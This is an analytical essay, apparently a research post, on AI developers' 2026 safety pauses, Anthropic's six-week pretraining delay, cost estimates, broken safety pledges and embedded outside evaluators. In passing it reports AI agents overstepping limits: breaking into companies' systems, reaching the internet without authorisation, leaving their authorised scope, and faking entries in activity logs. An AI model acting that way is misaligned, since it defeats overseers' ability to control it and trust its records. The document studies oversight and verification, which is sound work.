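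Alphabet also has less to lose than most rivals if Anthropic wins, because its stake in the company was worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. In models of races between developers, a developer takes more care when it loses less from a rival's success. But Google and Amazon are also Anthropic's suppliers and resellers, and 47% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came through their cloud platforms. Although neither has ordinary voting rights in Anthropic, a partner on that scale can push for what it wants when contracts come up for renewal.

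### The price of a six-week delay

Suppose that Fernhill sells $52 billion a year, or $1 billion a week, and releases its next model six weeks late. It doesn't lose six weeks' revenue, because customers go on paying for the models it already has. It loses what the new model would have added. If that model would have raised sales by 30% from its first day, the delay costs

6 × $0.3 billion = $1.8 billion,

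or about 3.5% of a year's revenue.

Fernhill saves little, since it has to pay for its rented chips anyway. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes the terms of Anthropic's contracts with SpaceXAI, which will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, or about $4.3 billion for six weeks. Such rent shouldn't be added to the lost sales, because Fernhill owes it on either schedule. Some of the chips could also serve customers or run safety experiments in the meantime.

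The estimate is much higher if the delay holds back all later growth too. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026. Suppose Fernhill were growing at that rate, new models caused all of the growth, and every later model also slipped by six weeks. Its sales would then run about 16% below their original path, a loss of about $8.5 billion in a year when it would otherwise have sold $52 billion. Competitors' price cuts and limits on computing power also affect growth, so this is closer to a bad case than a forecast.

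Other losses depend on what rivals do. If a competitor releases a better model in week three, some customers will switch permanently, and Fernhill cannot know how many. Anthropic earned nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue from two customers, and many of its large clients had no long-term contract, so losing one customer could cost more than all the losses calculated so far. A company that uses its models for research also gets its best research tool six weeks late, and nobody has measured the resulting loss well.

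The share price is even less predictable. Investors might sell because they expect slower growth, or they might be relieved that the company held back a dangerous product. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, a 1% fall costs shareholders $15 billion, over eight times the lost sales in the first estimate.

A delay can also prevent losses. Suppose an accident with the new model would cost Fernhill $100 billion and everyone else $500 billion. A delay that costs $1.8 billion is worthwhile for Fernhill's shareholders only if it makes the accident at least 1.8 percentage points less likely. If everyone's losses are counted, a reduction of 0.3 points is enough. An ordinary company would normally use the first figure, whereas the directors of a public benefit corporation may use the second. But nobody can yet say how much six weeks of safety work reduces the chance of an accident, so a board determined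 to release the model could estimate the reduction at almost zero.

### Founders' and employees' shares

The people making this decision own large stakes in the company. Dario Amodei held about 245 million shares at the end of September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and the other six founders each held nearly as many. His shares were worth about $20 billion at the offer price. All seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, which would leave Amodei with about $4 billion.

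The pledge weakens a founder's personal motive to keep the share price up but doesn't remove it. A founder who cares about his chosen causes has a reason to want the donation to be large. Anyone keeping $4 billion also has plenty to lose from either a delay or a disaster, and a disaster could hurt the share price more.

Employees have a more immediate financial interest. They could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, but restrictions on selling the rest can last up to 180 days. An engineer with shares worth $5 million at the offer price could have sold $500,000 worth. If the price fell by 20% before she could sell any more, she would lose $900,000. Anthropic's delay came during this period, so she could have had a strong financial incentive to oppose the delay or to say nothing about a safety problem that might lengthen it.

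But money isn't the only thing that shapes what employees want. Many people join a company like Anthropic because of its mission, and more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers publicly supported pacing in July. An engineer who can't sell her shares for six months also has more reason to worry about a catastrophic release than one who can sell tomorrow. Her shares give her the most reason to oppose a delay when it would lower the price immediately and the harm it prevents would come only after she had sold. Employees' Class E votes are also awkward, because if Mowshowitz is right, they let people with a large financial stake help overrule trustees chosen for having none.

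### Freedom to be cautious without a duty to be

Founder control and a public purpose protect cautious decisions from shareholders. Investors in Anthropic cannot replace the founders for delaying a model, and shareholders who sued over the lost money would have to overcome a public purpose that permits the delay. Anthropic warned buyers in its filing that some decisions "may conflict with" its financial interests, even in the long term. Investors bought $81 billion of shares despite this warning.

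Critics answer that the same protection also covers a decision to rush. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly, according to Head Topics. The outlet also reports that Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks the trust can hold Anthropic to account on safety only up to a point. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

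The critics' reading fits the documents better. The accounts of Anthropic's prospectus describe no clause under which a given test result must stop a release, and even OpenAI's stricter conditions leave the decision to a committee's judgement. The first reading does explain why Anthropic can be cautious in a way that a company whose investors can remove its managers may not be able to. The founders' character therefore matters more, because they could use their votes to protect a delay or to end one.

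Anthropic could turn some of this freedom into a duty by writing a trigger into its certificate of incorporation, the founding document that sets out each share's rights. But shareholders can amend the certificate, and the founders hold 50.1% of the general vote. The clause would bind the founders only if amending it also required the consent of someone they did not control, such as a trust that they and their employees could no longer overrule.

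## How safety promises fared when they became costly

Between 2023 and 2025, frontier developers made several written safety promises meant to turn caution from a choice into a duty. They later dropped or loosened some and did not fully carry out others. In 2026, some of the same companies paused training or withheld models, mostly because of incidents rather than those promises.

### Promises made in advance

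Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 sorted models into levels by how dangerous they could be and listed the safeguards each level required. Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its existing ones reached a level before the safeguards for it were ready. The company itself ran the tests that determined a model's level, and it could change both the tests and the required safeguards.

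The policy did affect Anthropic's decisions. In May 2025, the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 belonged at a higher level, so it released the model with the stricter safeguards. But Anthropic never announced a pause under the policy, and version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, no longer contains the pledge to pause. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

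Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Gan's model gives this argument some support, since restraint by one developer achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule does. But Anthropic could have argued the same in 2023, when it made the promise. It had hoped that rivals and governments would adopt similar rules, and by 2026 no binding rule of that kind existed. Its models had also come much closer to the levels at which keeping the pledge could have hurt its business. The new condition will seldom apply, because American frontier developers are, by Amodei's own account, rarely more than a few months apart.

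In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out how to align AI far more capable than people, and promised to give it, over four years, 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. This was less generous than it sounded, because the amount would not rise as OpenAI acquired more computing power. If OpenAI's supply grew 3.3-fold a year, like the world's stock of AI chips, the promised amount would equal about 6% of the total after one year and less than 2% after two. The promise also had no schedule, so OpenAI could provide little early on without clearly breaking it.

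In May 2024, Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to its share. Its two leaders left that month, and OpenAI dissolved it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Axios, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024).

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities it tests for and the safeguards it requires. The revised version allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. If every developer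 adopted such a clause, one release of a high-risk system without adequate safeguards could lead them all to weaken theirs.

The promise with the strictest wording came from a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, told governments that they would set thresholds for intolerable risk, and would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below them. The promise covers training as well as release, and makes no exception for a company whose rivals are close behind. However, each company sets its own thresholds and can raise them, and there is no penalty for breaking the promise. The companies also promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had done so by then, while xAI had published only a draft.

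### Pauses at OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI's first pause of 2026 followed the attack on Hugging Face. On 18 August it announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. In Fortune, Kahn (2026) listed the pause alongside new security controls. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after that run resumed.

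OpenAI's second pause, in September, was broader. After an agent got onto the internet without authorisation, the company stopped training its most capable models and stopped testing or running them with tools. It said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of 30 November by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, does not say when the pause ended. AISI has since tested GPT-6.2 Astra, which suggests that work on new models resumed some time ago. Outsiders cannot calculate what the pause cost without knowing its end date.

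OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. KTVU reports that OpenAI researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company spoke of balancing the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is the clearest case in 2026 of a developer withholding a nearly finished product because of how it behaved. OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra on the market, so it lost less than a company with no other product would have.

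*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Altman also gave safety as a reason for putting off a stock market listing, saying that OpenAI had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Before the September pause, he had told employees that the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading developers, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). The condition that others also slow down is important. OpenAI paused on its own twice, but each time after an incident, when continuing would have risked another break-in and more legal trouble.

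Meta slowed down too. Mark Zuckerberg said it had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). But he implied in September that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

### Anthropic before November

Anthropic's record of delays starts with the first version of Claude. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held it back for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the new technology was. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime and won most of the public's attention. The delay probably cost Anthropic more, relative to its size, than anything it has done since, and it happened before the Responsible Scaling Policy existed.

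In October 2026, Amodei defended Anthropic's record by pointing out that it had held Mythos back for four months (Constantin, *I take responsibility*, 2026). During the summer, after finding that its models had broken into three companies' systems, Anthropic stopped cybersecurity tests run by outside firms. It also paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

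Amodei says that Anthropic has given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead "at many points". thezvi thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the short term and sometimes doesn't, and that in some cases circumstances force its decision in ways outsiders can't easily see.

### The November decision

On 30 November, Amodei announced several measures, the best known of which is a delay to pretraining. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that Anthropic had decided its next generation of models required a higher standard of alignment and security than the company had at the time. Anthropic therefore moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by then. Amodei said that neither an incident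 nor a credible concern about one prompted the decision.

He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. If the "few months" that usually separate American developers means three, six weeks is almost half that gap. It is also 12% to 23% of the six to 12 months by which he thinks they lead Chinese models.

Anthropic is using the time to move more staff into alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It had already transferred dozens of technical staff to these areas indefinitely, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running models efficiently). *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, are now following. How big a shift this is depends on the size of the teams they left, since 100 people would be a quarter of a staff of 400 but 5% of a staff of 2,000.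 By comparison, OpenAI moved about a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August.

Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The total doesn't show how serious they were. Scripps News adds that Anthropic is building new computing systems to protect its models' weights from theft. Extra time plausibly helps with that work, because replacing hardware halfway through a training run would be difficult.

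### Fourteen days before a model helps build the next

Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier", it may use that model for safety research but not for research on making future models more capable. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The wait slows the loop in which each model helps to build the next, and gives people time to study the new model first.

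The delay it causes depends on how much better the new model is at research. If the wait lasts w days and the new model makes research m times as fast as the old one, then

added delay = w × (1 − 1/m)

Suppose Fernhill's new model makes its research 20% faster. During a 14-day wait, researchers using the old model do work that would have taken 11.7 days with the new one, so Fernhill falls only 2.3 days behind. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the same wait would put Fernhill seven days behind. The wait therefore has a larger effect as recursive self-improvement gets stronger, but it can never delay Fernhill by more than 14 days per model. A 60-day wait, the shortest that Amodei wants Congress to require, would put Fernhill ten days behind in the first case and 30 in the second.

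Anthropic itself decides which models count as advancing the frontier. It could also avoid the wait by training a series of small improvements, none of which counted as an advance by itself, and using each one immediately. The wait is still the most precise of its November measures, because Anthropic specified beforehand what starts it and how long it lasts.

### Limits on release, and what was exempt

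Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers, programs that detect attempted misuse. It also limited full internal use of one frontier model until it had done more testing, as Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Amodei called the resulting delays "costly" but gave no amount in these reports.

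The exemptions are large. All models already on sale remain available, and smaller-scale research continues. Amodei acknowledges in a footnote that this research will let Anthropic recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. If Anthropic recovered two of the six weeks, the actual delay would be four weeks.

While it delays pretraining, Anthropic can also continue reinforcement learning on models it has already pretrained. The delay may hold back one major source of improvement, but Anthropic can still make more capable models.

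### The models released three weeks earlier

Anthropic released its two most capable public models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone can pay for Fable, which blocks most cybersecurity tasks, but only vetted organisations can use Mythos. Anthropic cut the price of a million input tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads, from $10 to $8 (Goel, *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*). That made Fable 20% cheaper than GPT-6 Astra during a price war (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*).

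The Indian Express' *Anthropic unveils Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 ahead of potential IPO* describes the two models as Anthropic's first frontier models since the company called for a slowdown. Fable 5.2 beat several rivals on most of the benchmarks that Anthropic ran itself. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that the evaluators AISI, METR and Frontier Design tested the underlying model before its release.

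The release is consistent with the pretraining delay, which concerns a model that doesn't exist yet, but it is harder to reconcile with a pause on releasing new frontier models. Most likely, the pause began after 9 November or applies only to models more capable than Fable 5.2. It could cover the three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* also describes postponed launches, which implies that at least one model was ready or nearly ready to launch.

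Even so, the order of events suited Anthropic. It put its best product on sale at a lower price, sold shares to the public, and then announced a delay that customers may not notice for months.

### What rivals did

On 12 September, Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, Google's main AI research group, joined the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in supporting a slower pace. That month, Google's Logan Kilpatrick said the company was seeing "early signs" of recursive self-improvement. Between mid-October and 18 November, Google released four Gemini 4 models, according to Freedom Bunker. Google says the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents.

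Google and Anthropic both launched products that autumn despite endorsing a slower pace, though the releases don't prove that either company ignored safety. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass people, but not a delay of its own. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that both companies have acknowledged they lose ground to competitors by slowing down.

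The table brings the promises and the delays together. "Company" in the last column means that the evidence is the developer's own account.

| Case | Trigger | What the company did | Known cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pledge to pause (2023) | Safeguards not ready for a model's level | Dropped the pledge in February 2026 | No announced pause | Public texts |
| OpenAI's 20% of computing power (2023) | None | Dissolved the team in May 2024 | Reportedly far below the promised share | Insiders, through the press |
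| Seoul commitments (2024) | Risk above the company's own threshold | Most large developers published frameworks | No announced halt | Public texts |
| OpenAI's rival clause (2025) | A rival's high-risk release without comparable safeguards | Allowed itself to adjust its requirements | None, since the clause loosens a promise | Public text |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Hugging Face attack | Paused some training for two weeks and held one run until 28 August | Weeks of training | Company |
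| OpenAI, September 2026 | Agent's unauthorised internet access | Paused training and tool use for its best models, with no end date given | Not quantified | Company |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour in tests | Shelved the October release | Sales from one version | Company and press |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Apparently its models' break-ins | Paused riskier training and outside cybersecurity tests | Several weeks of some work | Company |
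| Meta's Muse model | Safety and security concerns | Delayed the launch | Not quantified | Company |
| Anthropic's next model | Alignment and security below a new standard | Delayed pretraining by at least six weeks | Up to six weeks, partly recoverable | Company |
| Anthropic's waiting period | A new model that "advances the frontier" | Will wait 14 days before using it in capability research | Less than 14 days per model | Company |
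| Anthropic's release limits | Weak misuse classifiers and unfinished testing | Paused general releases and limited one model internally | "Costly", with no amount | Company |

### Restraint, pressure, marketing or scheduling

The case that Anthropic showed real restraint rests on its having given up several things at once. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, points out that the company moved researchers off capabilities work as well as announcing a delay. People who build frontier models are scarce, and a company that only wanted good publicity could have announced the delay without moving them. The decision also went further than version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy required, since Anthropic did not have the big lead over rivals that would have obliged it to pause.

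Public pressure is another possible explanation. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory, and Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company. The timing suggests that these events were not the main cause. Pretraining was due to begin in November, so Anthropic had probably already decided to delay it around the time of the protest, and it had been moving staff for months. Political pressure had been growing since at least September, when Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

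The extra six weeks are just as useful for safety work even if the company slowed down because of pressure. Its motive matters more for predicting what it will do next, because a company that delayed in response to protests could speed up again once the protests end.

Investors did not treat the delay as a disaster. Anthropic's shares had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before, but on 30 November they rose 15.9% to close at $106.45, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News. The rise added about $3.6 billion to the value of Amodei's 245 million shares, before accounting for his pledge to give most of them away. Amodei couldn't have known that the shares would rise, though sceptics can say that a warning about dangerous AI also advertises powerful AI. One day's trading can't isolate the effect of one announcement, and rumours were also circulating that Anthropic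 had used AI to find ways to defeat encryption. Anthropic has not confirmed the rumours, and some experts think they are exaggerated.

David Sacks, a former Trump official, wrote in September that if OpenAI and Anthropic didn't slow down voluntarily, their proposals were an election trick or "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape rules in their own favour. A unilateral delay counts in Anthropic's favour by that standard, though a short one with large exemptions may not satisfy him.

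The most awkward possibility is that little changed. Another commenter, Archimedes, asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on their later training anyway. The three unreleased models fit this suspicion, as does the need for new secure computing systems, which might have delayed the start regardless. Jacob Young replies in the same discussion that Amodei made the claim so publicly that someone inside would expose a sham. That is somewhat reassuring, but an employee would have to know that the original plan was false, and staff with unsold shares have a financial reason to keep quiet. Anthropic's listing also discourages false claims, because investors can sue over materially false statements.

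On the public evidence, it seems most likely that Anthropic acted partly out of restraint and partly out of convenience. The staff transfers are hard to explain as publicity alone, but the delay it chose did not affect the products it was selling. It is unknown how much of the six weeks Anthropic would have lost anyway.

### Evidence that would settle it

Anthropic's records could answer much of this. The most useful would be:

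- The training plan and chip reservations as they stood before the decision. If the plan already had pretraining starting in January, the delay was a matter of scheduling.
- A log of what the reserved chips did during the six weeks. Safety experiments would support the claim of restraint, and large-scale reinforcement learning to raise capability would weaken it.
- A dated record of the decision, to compare with the protests, the share sale and the political calendar.
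- The standard of alignment and security that Anthropic set for January, written down before the work began.

An embedded evaluator could check the first three without publishing trade secrets. The fourth matters most for judging the January decision. If Anthropic missed its own standard and extended the delay while Google or OpenAI moved ahead, the case for restraint would become much stronger, especially if the share price fell. If it began pretraining in January without saying what it had needed to achieve, outsiders would know that it had waited but not whether it had met its standard.

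## How outsiders could check a safety promise

An embedded evaluator could settle much of the doubt about Anthropic's six-week delay if the company let the evaluator see the right records and report the findings. Rivals need that information as much as the public does. When each company will slow down only if it believes the others are slowing down too, rivals have no reason to match a promise that nobody can check.

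### What an outsider would need to see

Suppose Fernhill makes three promises. It will not start a large training run for six weeks, it will not use its newest model for capability research for 14 days, and it will finish a list of tests before releasing that model.

The promise not to train is the hardest to check, because the outsider has to show that something did not happen, which means accounting for all of Fernhill's computing power. With 100,000 chips, six weeks provide about 101 million chip-hours. If the logged jobs add up to only 90 million, 11 million are missing. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, that is enough for an unlogged training run of about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, roughly a sixth of the 10^26 at which California's main AI safety law starts to apply. The outsider would also need Fernhill's rental contracts, since Fernhill could train on somebody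 else's chips, and enough technical access to tell whether a job logged as "testing" was really pretraining.

To check the promise about internal use, an outsider needs to know when training ended, who had access to the model, and what they did with it. Reading every session is impractical, but sampling works well. If 2% of sessions broke the rule, a random sample of 200 would include at least one violation 98% of the time. Judging purpose is harder, because the same experiment can serve both safety and capability. The logs must also be complete. Agents at OpenAI had already faked entries in their records, and in October METR urged developers to treat the tools that record AI activity as security-critical infrastructure, according to METR's *Updates*.

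Tests are easier to check. Before testing starts, Fernhill gives the outsider the list of tests, the pass marks and a digital fingerprint of the model. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights, so on release day the outsider checks that it still matches. The outsider also has to see every attempt, because Fernhill could otherwise report only the pass. A model with a one-in-five chance of passing a test by luck has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

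### From reading documents to working inside

*Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude consisted of informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements and should not be called audits. By 2026, METR was reviewing companies' own risk reports. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it saw a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its February report.

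An outside reviewer depends on what the company hands over. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that when METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of three visits, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. In May, Apollo Research (2026) warned that without deeper access, outsiders may soon find it hard to verify companies' claims about loss of control.

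Under the plan that Amodei published in September, evaluators embedded in a company would verify that it follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models. They would have offices, access badges and company laptops, the Los Angeles Times reported.

### What Anthropic has allowed

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of Anthropic's models remain off limits. Staff may otherwise talk to the evaluators as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent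 chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it says it generally tries to share such details when they matter. METR's other researchers cannot see the embedded team's work, even if they collaborate with Anthropic on something else.

METR may publish its findings about risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories it defined beforehand. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

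These terms are better than the ones Anthropic had sought shortly before. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict editorial control, and one said Anthropic's position appeared to have changed by 8 October. Anthropic disputed that this described all of its discussions. The companies reasonably feared that evaluators might carry secrets to rivals. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key to public models, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

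Anthropic has three tiers of outside evaluators, and only METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can publish without Anthropic's approval. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

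On paper, METR has enough access to check the 14-day wait and much of the training delay, and its right to report on Anthropic's "practices" would cover both. But information about computing power and training is commercially sensitive, so METR might be able to publish its conclusion but not the figures behind it. Anthropic's redactions already caused this problem in METR's November assessment of the company's research pace.

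### OpenAI's narrower agreements

Altman promised in September to match Anthropic. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for a first phase. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI offered them "deep access", including source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers. Most of the details come from announcements quoted at length in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

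| Evaluator | What it examines | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run; a broader study of monitoring awaits agreement |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
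| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

What Apollo can publish depends on the details of its terms with OpenAI. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unflattering. Apollo can't publish what an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the statement, Apollo can report the refusal. So if an engineer told Apollo that managers had skipped a test, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence to publish the claim.

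These are useful investigations by credible organisations, but they fall short of Altman's promise. The evaluators have no access to Slack, where much of a company's daily conversation takes place, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. thezvi also points out that none of the four studies checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the main purpose of embedding evaluators. OpenAI could break all three of Fernhill's promises during this phase without any of the four studies covering it. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase and expects longer engagements later.

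### Who pays, and who can end the arrangement

In September, Anthropic named Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, and Anthropic will pay for Faculty's work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR, by contrast, accepts no compensation for risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, although companies give it free use of their models. In August, METR reported about $71 million in funding commitments over six months.

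METR employs its evaluators, but Anthropic controls the building and the network. The arrangement is voluntary, and the press accounts mention no outside body that would have to agree before Anthropic could end it. Companies taking part in METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* could also withdraw partway through for any reason. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Even without a threat, they understand that a harsh report could be their last. METR and Redwood admitted that a similar worry influenced their report on the Hugging Face attack.

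Critics also object to personal and financial ties. The writer Kevin Bass alleges that Anthropic shares donated by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz help fund foundations that support METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* did not verify this. It reports that Moskovitz says all his Anthropic shares are in his foundation, and that the head of Coefficient Giving, one of the organisations Bass named, denies that it received them. Protos also quotes a commenter who noted that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is married to a co-founder of Coefficient Giving. David Sacks has questioned METR's independence on similar grounds. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives.

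METR's answer covers direct payment but not a donor whose wealth depends on Anthropic. In its published work, METR found that one of Anthropic's self-assessments lacked adequate support, which is evidence against the idea that METR protects the company. Bass would probably be unmoved, because he argues that alarming stories about AI also raise Anthropic's value. But if both praise and criticism count as signs of bias, no report by METR could clear METR of bias. A fairer test would be to give the same evidence to a second evaluator with different donors and compare the conclusions.

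Accenture's conflict is easier to establish. In September, more than 100 researchers, later more than 200, signed a letter on what makes an embedded evaluator independent. It says that frontier developers should not own or govern evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings. Accenture fails the second condition. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that it has run a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership announced in December 2025. A possible acquisition can also create a conflict. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned the idea down.

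Pooled funding would remove some of the pressure on evaluators to be lenient. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund, and Anthropic agrees that money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. A company could then no longer reward a lenient evaluator by paying it more. It could still choose a lenient one, though, so someone outside the company should appoint the evaluator.

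### Bank supervisors who saw the problem

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but acknowledges that the parallel isn't perfect. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 shows that such supervision can miss problems even when it has the force of law.

SVB had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March, and regulators closed the bank the next day. That April, the Federal Reserve published a review of its own conduct, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. The Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers first, but also found that supervisors had not grasped how vulnerable SVB had become as it grew, and had not forced it to fix the problems they found. SVB had 31 open supervisory warnings when it failed, about three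 times the average for similar banks. In several annual examinations, supervisors had noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk, but they issued a formal finding only in November 2022. They were planning to lower its rating when it collapsed.

Access and expertise alone don't ensure action. The supervisors could have imposed penalties and restrictions, but they still moved too slowly. METR can't impose either, so if it found that Anthropic had ignored a warning 31 times, it could only report the finding.

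But being able to criticize a company publicly is still useful. Bank supervisors normally keep their findings secret, partly because a public warning can start a bank run. A public warning about an AI model wouldn't similarly make the model more dangerous, unless it revealed a weakness that attackers could use. The SVB case is therefore weak evidence about how well public criticism would work on an AI company. Bank examiners also have measures agreed over decades, such as capital and liquidity ratios, while AI evaluators are still developing theirs.

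### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers' employees do some of the certification work on its behalf. Boeing staff did so for the 737 MAX. Two of these planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because it relied on readings from a single faulty sensor.

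A September 2020 report by the House of Representatives' transportation committee described a 2012 Boeing simulator test in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no sign that they had told the agency. The report also cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of these representatives who answered said they had experienced undue pressure. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful than in its early design, and FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know the full extent of the change.

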